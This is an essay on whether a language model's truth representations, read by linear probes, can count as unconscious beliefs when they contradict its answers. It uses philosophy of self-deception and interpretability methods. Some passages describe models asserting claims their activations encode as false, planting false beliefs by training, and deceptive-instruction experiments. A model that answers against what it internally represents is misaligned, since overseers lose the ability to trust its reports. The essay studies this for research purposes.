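# Inaccessibility to self-report as the mark of unconscious belief in language models

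## A model that says one thing while its activations encode another

Some philosophers use the term "unconscious belief" for a belief that a person holds but cannot acknowledge. A similar question arises for large language models, because researchers can inspect a model's internal activity as well as its answers, and the two can conflict.

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether the statement "The usual oven temperature for a cake is 450°F" is true, and the model answers "yes". Why it gives that answer doesn't matter here. The researcher has also trained a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to separate statements the model processes as true from those it processes as false. The probe classifies the cake statement as false, which is correct, since the usual temperature is about 350°F. This example is invented but close to real experiments. In *Believe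 It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted the same false claim, among others, in language models and tested how deeply the models had adopted it.

People can show a similar pattern. A man with a bad cough tells his family that it is nothing, and as far as anyone can tell he isn't lying. Yet he puts off every medical appointment, leaves the room when the conversation turns to illness, and has lately been putting his papers in order. His family may well conclude that at some level he knows he is ill. The man and the model each avow some claim p, meaning that they state it as their own belief, either by asserting p or by saying "I believe p". In both cases there is separate evidence of a belief that not-p, and no obvious sign of an intent to mislead. Avowal-gap accounts, a family of views in philosophy, hold that such a man sincerely avows p while unconsciously believing not-p,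 and that his inability to avow the second belief is what makes it unconscious.

The comparison has a weakness, because the family infers the contrary belief from what the man does, while the researcher infers it from a pattern in the model's activations that may or may not affect the model's behavior.

So it is an open question whether the pattern is a belief. A neutral name for it is "truth representation", meaning the pattern of activation that a truth probe reads. Some researchers use stronger words in a technical sense. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) say that a model "knows" a verdict to the degree that a linear classifier can predict the verdict from the model's internal state, and "expresses" it to the degree that someone could predict it from the emitted answer. By that definition, the model in the cake case knows that the statement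 is false but does not express it. The definition is useful for measurement, but a state can meet it whatever role the state plays in the model.

Before attributing a belief to a model, Slocum and colleagues look not only at how it represents a claim internally, but also at whether the claim survives challenge and whether the model uses it in tasks that only indirectly involve it, such as writing code for a smart oven. If the cake model answers "yes" to the direct question but writes 350°F into the oven code, the case for a contrary belief becomes much stronger. If it writes 450°F, the probe's output looks more like a trace of an earlier belief. They also warn that a probe may tell a claim apart from true statements even if the model doesn't disbelieve it, since the probe may have picked up some other difference.

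Whether the "yes" is sincere is no easier to settle. A sincere avowal is made without intent to mislead and not as part of a role or a game. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), the experimenters told models to answer falsely, and a mismatch produced that way is more like acting or lying than self-deception. The cake prompt contains no such instruction. That removes one reason for calling the "yes" insincere, but it doesn't show that the "yes" is sincere. Villuri and colleagues describe how a mismatch could arise without any intent. The last stage of training rewards answers that people like and doesn't directly supervise the internal states, so it could pull the answers away from what the model computes. A "yes" produced this way is hard to classify in human terms.

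Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a user could easily get chatbots of the time to retract a statement or defend inconsistent positions just by suggesting that the chatbots were wrong. They argue that such systems lack the stable viewpoint that would give their utterances determinate meanings. If that is right, there may be nothing for the "yes" to be sincere about. Newer models may hold their ground better, but the requirement of a stable viewpoint would still apply to them.

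One "yes" also doesn't establish that the model could not report the state, because the researcher has asked only one question in one form. The coughing man might tell a friend who asked more gently that he is frightened, and the model might answer "no" to a differently worded question. Unavailability to report is a matter of degree, ranging from content that is missing from one answer to a state that stays out of reports even after the model is trained to report it. Much of the dispute is about which degree an experiment demonstrates.

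### From the prompt to the answer

The model produces its "yes" at the end of a calculation, and the probe measures its activations partway through. First the program cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 4B, the small Google model in *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), has 34 layers and keeps 2,560 numbers for each token position.

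No layer starts afresh. Each one reads the current list, calculates an update and adds the update to what was already there:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + block_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

Here h_0 is the embedding and block_ℓ is everything that layer ℓ computes. The running total is called the residual stream. This way of describing the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Within a layer, an attention step brings in information only from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then works on each position separately. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that, as a result, only the last position has access to the entire input. Researchers studying how a model assesses a statement therefore usually examine the activations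 at that position, just before the answer begins.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular run. They change with every prompt, while its weights, which are set during training, stay the same. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "activations" and "representations" interchangeably, as much of the field does, but "truth representation" is a narrower term.

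After the last layer, a matrix turns the list at the last position into one score, called an output logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

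For a yes-or-no question, the useful quantity is the margin, the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". Suppose the cake statement produces logits of 3.1 and 2.6. The margin is 0.5, and if only those two words are considered, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 62 per cent. A program that always picks the more likely word prints "yes", just as it would at 99.9 per cent, so the printed word leaves out information that was in the model's output. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) recovers some of it by asking a model to choose between the letters A for correct and B for incorrect, and using A's share of their combined probability as a graded verdict. The margin matters in the cake case because content that shows up there is much closer to speech than content that only a probe can find.

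### Reading activations and changing them

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

P(true | x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The list x holds the activations at one layer and one position. To train the probe, the researcher runs the model on statements that she knows to be true or false, records the activations, and adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probe's outputs match the labels. Training the probe does not change the model. Slocum and colleagues trained their probe on layer 35 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using 200 true and false items built from an encyclopaedic dataset.

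Those labels record what is true in the world, and no one has a separate list of which statements the model internally classifies as true. The claim that the probe shows how the model *processes* a statement is therefore an inference. It assumes that the model internally classifies most of the training statements correctly, so that a direction that tracks truth on them also tracks how the model classifies a new statement.

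A probe's success on its training statements proves very little. With 2,560 numbers for each statement and only 200 statements, some linear rule will fit almost any set of labels, even labels assigned by coin toss. The probe has to be tested on examples that weren't used in training. Villuri and colleagues use a demanding version of this test. Their materials contain 30 logical structures, and they train on 29, test on the one left out, and repeat until each structure has been left out once. A probe for the cake case would need a comparable check on subjects far from baking, because it might otherwise have learned only a superficial pattern, such as that sentences with large numbers in them tend to be false.

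Even a probe that passes may be detecting information that the model never uses. Millière and Buckner compare probing to recovering a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. An observer with good enough equipment could do this, but the pond would still not represent the word. They list three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories set for representation: the pattern must carry information about a feature, it must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the system must be able to misrepresent the feature. Standard probing provides evidence only about the first condition.

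To test influence, researchers intervene, and one common intervention is steering with a vector. In a simple version the researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, for instance true statements and false ones, and subtracts the average activations for one set from the average for the other. The difference is a vector v. On a later run she adds a multiple of it to the residual stream at some layer,

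h′ = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers continue from the altered state. The number α sets how hard she pushes. *Self-Improving Model Steering* (2025) describes the more general form, in which a learned function takes the place of simple addition. In the cake case the researcher could push the activations towards "true" and watch whether the recipe code changes too. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) combines the two tools on claims that a source text does not support, with probes to look for a single direction that separates them from supported ones and steering to test whether the direction has a causal role.

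Steering a model hard enough can put it into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, and a change in its answer may then reflect the disturbance more than the added content. Steering is also useful in experiments on introspection, because a researcher can plant a state whose content she already knows and then ask the model about it.

Many of these experiments give their results as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hanley and McNeil showed in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (1982) that, in medical diagnosis, this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a truth probe, it is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. If a probe gives three true statements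 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all six scores moved above 0.5 and kept their order, a classifier with its cut-off at 0.5 would label every statement true and get half of them wrong, but the AUROC would still be 0.89. A model's yes-or-no margin can likewise rank statements well even when every answer is "yes". An AUROC also describes a whole set of statements. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 still puts about one pair in twenty in the wrong order, and the cake statement could be one of the statements it misranks.

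### Reports about the world and reports about oneself

After seeing the probe's output, the researcher can ask the model about cakes again. If it replies that the usual temperature is not 450°F, it has given a first-order report, a statement about the world that facts about baking make true or false. Or she can ask how the model represents the statement that the usual temperature is 450°F. If it replies "I represent that statement as false", it has given a second-order report, a statement about its own state that its activations make true or false.

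A model could give either report without the other. To answer "not-p", it has to draw on what it has stored about baking, but it needs no information about its own activations, much as a person can name the capital of France without thinking about their own mind. Conversely, a model that has seen the probe's output could repeat "I represent that statement as false" and still answer "yes" to the question about cakes. People do something similar when they accept a therapist's account of what they really believe, but it still doesn't feel like their own view.

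The grammar of a sentence doesn't always show whether it is a report about the speaker's beliefs or about the world. "I believe the usual temperature is 350°F" mentions the speaker, but most people who say it are making a slightly cautious statement about the temperature for baking cakes.

A correct second-order report does not establish that a model has privileged access, which is information about one's own states that an observer of the same inputs and outputs lacks. The model could infer that it represents the statement as false from its own earlier "no", or by reasoning that any system trained on thousands of recipes would do so. An outsider with the same transcript could draw the same conclusion. A model that fails to describe its activations may also still be able to say that 450°F is wrong. Later sections therefore specify which of the two reports each experiment tests.

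The question is whether experiments on model introspection can show that a truth representation like the one in the cake case is unavailable to the model's own report, and whether that would make it an unconscious belief. The evidence includes philosophical argument and psychological experiments on what people cannot report. Experiments on models compare truth probes with the models' answers, and test whether models can predict their own behaviour or labels taken from their own activations. Others use concept injection (planting the activation pattern for a concept and checking whether the model notices it), try to train models to report what probes find, or use the Jacobian lens, which directly measures what a model is ready to say.

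## Philosophical arguments for unavailability as the mark of unconscious belief

The coughing man says he is well but behaves like someone who thinks he is ill. The simplest account is that he believes both. Most philosophers who write about self-deception find this hard to accept without qualification, and one way to qualify it is to say that he has no access to one of the two beliefs.

### Why the contrary belief has to be hidden

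The difficulty comes from modelling self-deception on ordinary deception. When one person deceives another about p, the deceiver believes not-p and gets the victim to believe p. If one man plays both parts, he must believe p and not-p at the same time. Philosophers call this the static paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) explains that holding two contradictory beliefs is strange but possible, because a person may never put the two together, whereas holding both in full awareness looks impossible. Porcher (2012), in *Against the Deflationary Account of Self-Deception*, gives a reason. On most accounts, a belief by its nature guides thought and action, so ascribing both beliefs to someone would explain and predict nothing. For example, if we knew only that a man believes he is ill and also believes he is well, we could not predict whether he will see a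 doctor.

According to Van Leeuwen's *Self-Deception* (2013), Brian McLaughlin (1988) held that the self-deceiver has a consciously accessible belief that p and an unconscious or inaccessible belief that not-p. On this view, a coughing man who deceives himself about his health believes both that he is well and that he is ill, but only the belief that he is well comes to mind when he considers his health.

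Robert Audi went further and removed the belief that p. Audi (1989), in *Self-Deception and Practical Reasoning*, amended the last condition of an account that he had developed in papers of 1982 and 1988. In outline, a person is self-deceived about p when:

1. the person unconsciously knows, or at least unconsciously and truly believes, that not-p;
2. the person sincerely avows p, or is disposed to;
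3. the person has a want that "non-waywardly" explains both the unconscious belief and the avowal.

The odd word in the last condition excludes some strange causal routes. If a woman wanted a neuropsychologist to manipulate her brain, and the neuropsychologist then produced the unconscious belief and the avowal in her, her want would explain her condition, but in the wrong way. Audi allows that this might be artificially induced self-deception, but in the normal case the want works from within the person's own mental life.

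In a 1982 example quoted in Porcher's *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?*, Audi describes Ann, who is dying of cancer and talks of recovery. Audi thinks that Ann avows that she will recover, meaning that she is disposed to affirm it verbally, but that she does not believe it. In a commentary published with Mele's *Real self-deception* (1997), he argues that a person can sincerely avow p without believing it. He adds that the readiness to avow is a main element in believing, so one could almost call it "virtual belief". Ann therefore has something close to a belief that she will recover, but she does not hold two contradictory beliefs.

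McLaughlin and Audi need the hidden belief to be unavailable for different reasons. For McLaughlin, its unavailability prevents a clash between two beliefs. Audi's self-deceiver has only the hidden belief, so it would have no other belief to clash with even if she were fully aware of it, but she would no longer be sincere. If Ann could tell, just by asking herself, that she believes she is dying, she would be lying or pretending to be hopeful when she talked of recovery.

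Van Leeuwen's *Spandrels of Self-Deception* groups Georges Rey with Audi. In 1988, Rey offered a related view that distinguished central attitudes, which combine with a person's preferences to produce most of their actions, from avowed attitudes, which produce what they sincerely say. In self-deception, the two kinds of attitude differ. Audi doubted that self-deception called for any attitude weaker than belief. Rey's version is the easiest to apply to a machine because it describes two sets of states with different effects. A model that answered "yes" about the cake and wrote 350°F into the oven code would fit the pattern, at least on the surface.

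### Whether a hidden belief is needed at all

Alfred Mele thinks that a gap between what someone avows and how she behaves need not show that she has an unconscious belief. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-deception* (1998), he describes Edna, who believes that her husband Ed is faithful despite strong evidence of an affair. Her wish that he be innocent affects how she interprets the evidence. She reasons, for instance, that a guilty man would hide, so Ed's seemingly intimate meetings in local taverns must be harmless. Suppose that she has also turned cool towards him and keeps asking where he has been. An avowal-gap theorist would take this as a sign that she knows the truth at some level. Mele replies that a suspicion would produce the same behaviour. Edna can believe that Ed is faithful and also believe that there is a significant chance she is wrong, and she could say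 both aloud without sounding confused.

For readers who prefer degrees of belief, Mele suggests reading "S believes that p" as "S believes that p to a degree greater than 0.5". If these degrees behave like probabilities, the degrees for p and not-p add up to 1, so they can't both be above 0.5. Edna might believe to degree 0.7 that Ed is innocent and to degree 0.3 that he is guilty. The 0.3 is enough to make her ask where he has been, and it is part of the same state of mind as her belief that he is innocent. The cake model's output was similarly split, with 62 per cent for "yes" and 38 per cent for "no". Output probabilities may not measure degrees of belief, but the comparison shows how a conflict can appear without a second, hidden belief.

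Another well-known case, invented by the philosopher Amélie Rorty, is harder for Mele. Dr. Androvna is a cancer specialist who ignores her own symptoms, which any junior medical student would recognise as those of late-stage, incurable cancer. She deflects her friends' questions about her condition. Although she is young and has never planned her finances, she is drawing up a detailed will. She has also begun to write effusive letters to distant friends and relatives, hinting at farewells and urging them to visit soon. Mele says that Androvna consciously believes there is a significant chance that she has cancer, but does not believe that she has it.

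Porcher raises two difficulties. He agrees with Paul Noordhof that it is unclear how long her belief that she is healthy could survive alongside that thought. He also argues that a wish alone can't explain avoidance. An author who wants a journal to accept his paper has no reason to avoid the editor's email unless he also represents, in some form, that the journal will or might reject the paper. If that is right, Mele too must accept that the self-deceiver represents not-p in some form, and the remaining dispute is over how strong that representation is. Porcher concludes that neither belief accurately describes the self-deceived.

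Some behaviour helps to show how strong a contrary belief is. Androvna's will is weak evidence of such a belief, because people insure their houses without believing they will burn down. Her farewell letters are better evidence, since they would be odd to write if she thought the chance was only modest. An avowal-gap theorist needs behaviour of the second kind, which makes sense only for someone close to certain that not-p.

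Lynch (2012), in *On the “Tension” Inherent in Self-Deception*, raises a different objection. Philosophers often say that self-deception involves tension, and Lynch finds that they use the word for two different things. Sometimes they mean nagging doubt, along with behaviour that hedges between p and not-p. He explains this by incomplete conviction, citing a 1987 experiment by Ziva Kunda. Students read an article claiming that caffeine put women at serious risk of a disease, then rated how convinced they were from 1 to 6. Women who drank a lot of coffee averaged about 3, and everyone else averaged about 3.5. If a wish usually shifts people's beliefs only this much, most self-deceivers never fully convince themselves, so we should expect them to have doubts.

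At other times philosophers mean that the person knows the truth and avoids it. Lynch calls this escapism rather than self-deception because, he argues, someone who believes only the truth isn't deceived. Audi can answer that Ann's avowal is sincere and comes close to being a belief, so her state of mind includes something false. He and others also raise a similar objection to Mele's account, in which self-deceivers seem to believe the falsehood single-mindedly and so look to them more like victims of delusion.

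However we define "self-deception", Lynch's description of the escapist bears on the question of unconscious belief, because it suggests that the belief is available and the person stays away from it. Kent Bach's commentary on Mele shows how that might work. A belief normally disposes you to think of what you believe when the subject comes up, and to use it in reasoning. A woman looking for her lost glasses doesn't search the refrigerator, because she believes that she never leaves them in kitchen appliances, and that belief can shape her search without crossing her mind. In self-deception, Bach says, the person resists the first disposition and may keep the second. A betrayed husband can regularly ask his wife where she has been and never let himself think that she is unfaithful. On this account the truth is "dangerously close at hand", and it can be very hard to tell whether the husband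 is unable to acknowledge it or unwilling to.

A further objection is that if an avowal affects little besides speech, it cannot easily explain other behaviour. Van Leeuwen's encyclopaedia article gives the example of a business owner who has seen every sign that her company is failing, but says that things are picking up and takes out a loan on the expectation of profits. If she merely avows that the business will recover, it is hard to see why she borrowed the money. McLaughlin can explain the loan, because in his account she believes that profits are coming. But he then has to say which of her two beliefs will guide her on a given occasion, and why.

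According to Eric Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández, the business owner doesn't believe that her company will recover, but she mistakenly believes that she does. Her avowal is sincere because she is reporting what she takes her own view to be, and she avoids her accountant because of what she actually believes about the company. This gives Lynch the falsehood he asks for, since she is wrong about her own mind. It also changes the role of unavailability, because the false second-order belief makes her self-deceived and her failure to report the contrary belief follows from it. The loan is still hard to explain, since people don't usually borrow money because of what they believe about their own beliefs.

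### Four grades of unavailability

These philosophers use words like "unconscious", "inaccessible" and "hidden" for quite different degrees of separation from speech. It helps to have four names.

Content is *unsaid* when it is missing from one particular answer. At a party someone asks the business owner how work is going, and she mentions her one good day of sales and leaves out the customer complaints. She may be deceiving herself, but she may also be lying or not want to talk about work.

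Content is *not elicitable* when no ordinary sincere question brings it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ellen, a student who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results and ignores her teacher's emails about her performance. Suppose her mother, a friend and the teacher each ask her kindly, in different words, how she is doing in the class, and each time she answers in good faith that she is doing fine. Another question of the same kind is unlikely to bring out a different answer.

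A state is *known only by inference* when the speaker can ascribe it to herself only from evidence that an outsider could also use. Androvna might read copies of her letters and conclude that she must have believed for weeks that she was dying. She may well be right, but she has no privileged access to the belief.

A state is *unreportable after training* if a person still can't report it after being trained to. Human vision provides a likely example. The brain judges distance partly from small differences between the images in the two eyes. People see the depth but can't report the differences, and nobody expects training with feedback to change that. By contrast, a trainee wine taster who can't name what she smells at first can do so after some months of practice.

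The grades don't quite form a single scale, because three of them concern whether the speaker reports the content at all, while "known only by inference" concerns how the speaker learned of it. A patient may therefore move from "not elicitable" to "known only by inference" just by hearing about the belief from a therapist, even though the belief itself hasn't changed.

Being unsaid is too weak a condition for the avowal-gap account, because every lie and polite omission also leaves a belief unsaid. Being not elicitable comes closer, but a determined liar can also conceal a belief however many questions he is asked. The account therefore requires both that the belief is not elicitable and that the avowal is sincere. This roughly matches Audi's use of "unconscious" in his papers of the 1980s, where a belief is unconscious if the person can't come to know that they have it without special self-scrutiny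 or help from someone else. Ordinary questions won't reveal such a belief to the person, but a good therapist might. If she does so by showing the patient a pattern in his behaviour, he knows of the belief only by inference.

The account does not require a state to remain unreportable after training, and a state that did would fit self-deception badly. Self-deceived people sometimes acknowledge the belief later, and then they say things like "I think I always knew". Bach's husband has to keep making an effort to avoid the thought because it keeps almost occurring to him. So if an experiment showed that a state in a language model stayed out of its reports however much the model was trained, that state would be more extreme than the belief Audi ascribes to Ann, and possibly of a different kind.

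### States too isolated to be beliefs

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stephen Stich noted that the mind contains many states that carry information and help to produce beliefs but don't seem to be beliefs themselves. He called them subdoxastic, which means "below belief". In his account, people can usually say what they believe, if they are attentive and have no motive to keep quiet, but they have no such access to subdoxastic states. Unlike subdoxastic states, beliefs also combine freely with other beliefs to produce new ones.

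Stich illustrates the second difference with grammar. Suppose the part of a woman's mind that processes language stores some rule r, which she has never heard of. She then comes to believe that if r is true, a famous linguist is badly mistaken. She won't conclude that he is, because her reasoning never combines the stored rule with that belief. If she had read r in a textbook and believed it, she would have drawn the conclusion at once.

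When a person can't report a state, Stich counts that as a reason to deny that the state is a belief, while avowal-gap theorists assume it is a belief and say that the inability to report it makes it unconscious. Both can be right if an unreportable state counts as a belief only when it is connected to the person's reasoning. Androvna's state meets this condition. Combined with what she knows about inheritance, it leads her to make a will, and combined with what she knows about her friends, it leads her to invite them to come soon. The stored grammar rule isn't connected to reasoning in this way, so it wouldn't count as a belief.

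The avowal-gap account therefore needs a contrary belief that is connected widely enough to reasoning to count as a belief but does not surface in speech. These requirements are hard to meet together because reasoning tends to end in conclusions that people can state. If Androvna concludes that her sister must visit before June, she can say so, and her sister can ask why June. To keep the belief from coming out, Androvna needs another explanation ready, and she will need more of them as the belief affects more of what she does. She would not need them if the state were cut off from reasoning as well, but then it would begin to look like the grammar rule. Likewise, if the cake model's truth representation affected nothing except the probe, its absence from the model's answers would count against calling it a belief.

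### Conscious beliefs that no one reports

Report is no more closely tied to consciousness than it is to belief. A dog that has watched its ball roll under the sofa lies down and stares at the gap. It can't report anything, but few people would conclude from this that its belief about the ball is unconscious. A man with severe aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, may be unable to say or write that the kettle is boiling, or to understand a question about it, yet he gets up and turns it off. He has trouble with language in general, while Ann speaks fluently about everything else, including her own health. An inability to report a belief is evidence that the belief is unconscious only when the ability to report is otherwise intact.

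Ned Block's *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness* (1995) gives report a smaller role in its account of access consciousness. A state is access-conscious when its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block gives speech the least weight of these because he wants to allow that animals without language can have access-conscious states. He also distinguishes access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like for the one who has it. A finding about what a system can report is therefore evidence about phenomenal consciousness only when combined with some further theory.

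Block's definition creates a problem for the avowal-gap account that the animals don't. Androvna's belief that she is dying seems to be a belief because it enters her reasoning and guides what she does, and these are also the features to which Block gives the most weight. So the better the evidence that she has the belief, the closer it comes to being access-conscious, with only speech missing. An avowal-gap theorist can answer that the belief guides her in the wrong way to be conscious. When she openly considers whether to make a will, she can't use "I am dying" as a reason, and she will give herself some other reason or none. That answer seems fair, but it makes the mark of unconscious belief her inability to use the belief in open deliberation, and her failure to report it becomes one symptom among several.

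In *Conscious Belief* (1978), D. H. Mellor held that to believe something consciously is to assent to it, and that to assent to p is to believe that one believes p. On this view, Ann's belief that she is dying is unconscious because she doesn't believe that she has it. Speech plays no part in the definition, so the man with aphasia is no longer a difficulty. If the dog has no concept of belief, it has no conscious beliefs in Mellor's sense, though it may have access-conscious states in Block's.

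Mellor's view also accounts for Funkhouser's business owner, who assents to something she doesn't believe. Androvna is a harder case after she reads her letters, because she now believes that she believes she is dying. Unless Mellor restricts how a second-order belief may arise, his view implies that her belief that she is dying has become conscious, even though she learned of it as a biographer would. Most people would say that she has found out about an unconscious belief. A person can therefore correctly report a belief that remains unconscious, so the report alone does little to show that the belief is conscious.

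### Looking at the world to answer a question about the mind

How people normally find out what they believe also affects what their answers can show. Gareth Evans observed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that when someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the state of the world, just as you would if they asked whether there will be one. You don't search your mind for a belief. Philosophers call this transparency, because you look through the question about your belief to the question about the facts.

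Richard Moran built an account of self-knowledge on this in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). In his narrower sense, you avow a belief when you answer from your own view of the matter. He contrasts this with attributing a belief to yourself as you might to a stranger. A patient in analysis may accept overwhelming evidence that she has some belief and still be unable to endorse the belief when she considers the facts for herself. Moran would say that she can attribute the belief to herself but can't avow it. He counts this as a failure of self-knowledge, even though everything she says about herself is true.

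In *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), Alex Byrne turns transparency into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. A person can apply the rule only when she takes p to be true, which means that she believes p, so the second-order belief it gives her is correct even if p is false. The rule is therefore safe to follow, although it looks reckless because most facts are ones that nobody believes.

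Byrne's rule creates a problem for Audi. If Ann reaches "I believe that I will recover" by this rule, she must take it to be true that she will recover, and then she believes it. Audi must either describe some other source for her avowal or accept, with McLaughlin, that she has both beliefs. Funkhouser and Fernández face the same choice, since the false second-order belief they attribute to self-deceivers can't have come from Byrne's rule.

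Transparency also weakens a natural test for hidden beliefs. After the coughing man denies that he is ill, a friend might ask, "But do you *believe* that you're ill?" If the man answers in the usual way, he returns to the question of whether he is ill, which he has already answered. His second "no" therefore doesn't show that he examined his mind and found no such belief. Experiments on language models face the same ambiguity, because a model's correct statement about its own state may be an answer to a question about the world.

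### The cost of saying it aloud

Suppose the man does detect the contrary belief but still insists that he is well. To report both, he would have to say, "I am not ill, but I believe that I am." This is a version of Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence could easily be true, since people often have false beliefs about their health, but it sounds absurd when the man says it about himself. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, give the usual explanation. To assert something is to present yourself as believing it, so the man presents himself as believing that he is well and then says he believes the opposite. They distinguish the omissive form, "p, but I don't believe that p", from the commissive form, "p, but I believe that not-p", which is the form of the coughing man's sentence.

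He can avoid the absurdity by dropping either assertion. If he stops insisting that he is well, the self-deception is over. If he stops reporting the contrary belief, an observer would see exactly what she would have seen if he had never detected it. Someone can therefore stay silent about a contrary belief he has access to because he is following the ordinary rules of assertion, so his silence is poor evidence of inaccessibility as long as he keeps asserting p.

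A person can sometimes sensibly say both that something is true and that she does not believe it. Zheng and colleagues discuss a woman on a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results and has crossed safely many times, but notices that she keeps stepping back as if the glass were about to give way. She might say, "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is", and have good grounds for each half. Her grounds for the second half come from watching her own behaviour, so she knows about her state only by inference. A person can admit to such a state without withdrawing what she asserts, although philosophers disagree about whether her overall position is rational.

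Zheng and colleagues also tested whether language models recognise the oddity. They built sentences from 200 propositions and asked 12 models whether a speaker called Robin made sense when she said them. Overall, the models accepted ordinary sentences most often, outright contradictions least often, and omissive Moorean sentences in between, as people do. In another version, Robin merely read the first half aloud from a worksheet and then added that she didn't believe it. Removing the clash in this way raised acceptance of the Moorean sentences by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't. For ordinary sentences, the increases were 6 and 15 points. The models' written reasoning suggests that they were recalling the paradox as a known rule. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku, for example, mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per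 cent of cases.

A model that has learned such a rule might avoid saying "I believe it's false" after saying "yes", regardless of what it can detect about its own states. The experiment doesn't show that models do this, because they were judging Robin's sentences, and only the omissive form. But a researcher can reduce the risk by using "represent" instead of "believe". "The usual temperature is 450°F, but I represent that statement as false" is peculiar, but it isn't strictly Moorean, because representing something as false may fall short of believing that it is false.

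### The missing motive

Even a belief that met all these demands would not amount to self-deception without a motive. According to Van Leeuwen, one of the few points on which writers about self-deception agree is that a desire, an emotion or something similar has to cause it. Audi makes this his third condition, and Mele, who denies that self-deception requires a hidden belief, also requires that a wish bias how the person handles evidence.

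The inaccessibility of a belief doesn't explain the motive behind self-deception. Lockie (2003), in *Depth psychology and self-deception*, distinguishes two ideas of the unconscious that are easily confused. The first covers everything in the mind that isn't conscious, such as the processing that lets us see depth. The second, which he calls the dynamic unconscious, consists of parts of the mind that have their own interests and conceal things from other parts. Lockie argues that only the dynamic unconscious can explain self-deception. His example is a man who thinks of himself as straight and turns his attention away whenever he remembers having sex with men. An ordinary limit on attention would not produce this pattern, because something in him has to recognise which memories are threatening before it can steer him away from them, and it must have a reason to do so. Mele would dispute that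 this requires a separate part of the mind, but he would agree that a wish is involved.

The cake model has no obvious counterpart to such a want. Villuri and colleagues suggest that training rewards answers people like, which might explain why the model says "yes", but the preference belongs to the people who gave the rewards. In this respect the model is more like the patient of Audi's neuropsychologist than like Ann, and it lacks even the patient's wish for the procedure. The model's history can't supply the missing want, because Audi holds that self-deception doesn't depend on history. He says in his commentary on Mele that if he is self-deceived, a perfect replica of him would also be self-deceived at the moment of its creation. The counterpart would have to be something in the model now that works like a want and keeps the contrary belief out of its answers.

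Without a motive for not knowing about its belief, the model would not be self-deceived on Audi's account, but it might still have an unconscious belief. Audi lists the belief and the motive as separate conditions for self-deception, and his notion of an unconscious belief does not require a motive.

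## Psychological experiments on what people cannot report

Ann and Dr. Androvna are invented, so a philosopher can stipulate what they believe. A psychologist who thinks a real person holds a belief she can't report needs independent evidence of the belief, and also has to rule out more ordinary explanations of her denial, such as caution or a badly chosen question.

### The voice-recognition experiments

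Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim (1979), in *Self-Deception: A Concept in Search of a Phenomenon*, proposed four criteria, which they considered necessary and sufficient for self-deception:

1. the person holds two contradictory beliefs;
2. she holds them at the same time;
3. she is not aware of one of them;
4. her lack of awareness is motivated.

Gur and Sackeim looked for such a state in people listening to recorded voices. Each participant said whether a voice was her own while they measured her skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. They took the spoken answer as evidence of one belief and the skin response as evidence of another. In the first experiment, with 60 undergraduates, the two sometimes did not match. A participant who said that her own voice was someone else's could still show the response that normally goes with recognising it. Other measures indicated that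 participants did not know they had made these errors.

The second experiment, with another 60 undergraduates, tested whether the errors were motivated. Before the voice task, the experimenters gave some students an experience of success and others one of failure. The students who had failed made more errors about their own voices, as if they wanted to avoid recognizing themselves, while those who had succeeded made more errors about other people's voices.

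In the cake case, the model's "yes" corresponds to the spoken answer and the probe's output to the skin response. In both cases, the researcher decides what the probe's output or the skin response means.

William Douglas and Keith Gibbins questioned that decision in 1983. They used the voices of participants' acquaintances and found a similar mismatch. *Voice recognition and self-deception* (Gibbins and Douglas, 1985) described the results for such voices as almost exactly the same. A student has no obvious motive for hiding from herself that she is listening to a classmate, so the mismatch can arise without the fourth criterion being met. The first criterion is also in doubt. If the skin response indicates only that the voice is familiar, a listener can have that response and believe the voice isn't hers without contradicting herself.

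The same objection applies to a truth probe. If the true statements in its training set were also more familiar than the false ones, the probe may have learned to detect familiarity instead of truth. It could be tested on popular misconceptions, which are familiar but false, or on obscure facts, which are unfamiliar but true. These would serve the same purpose as an acquaintance's voice.

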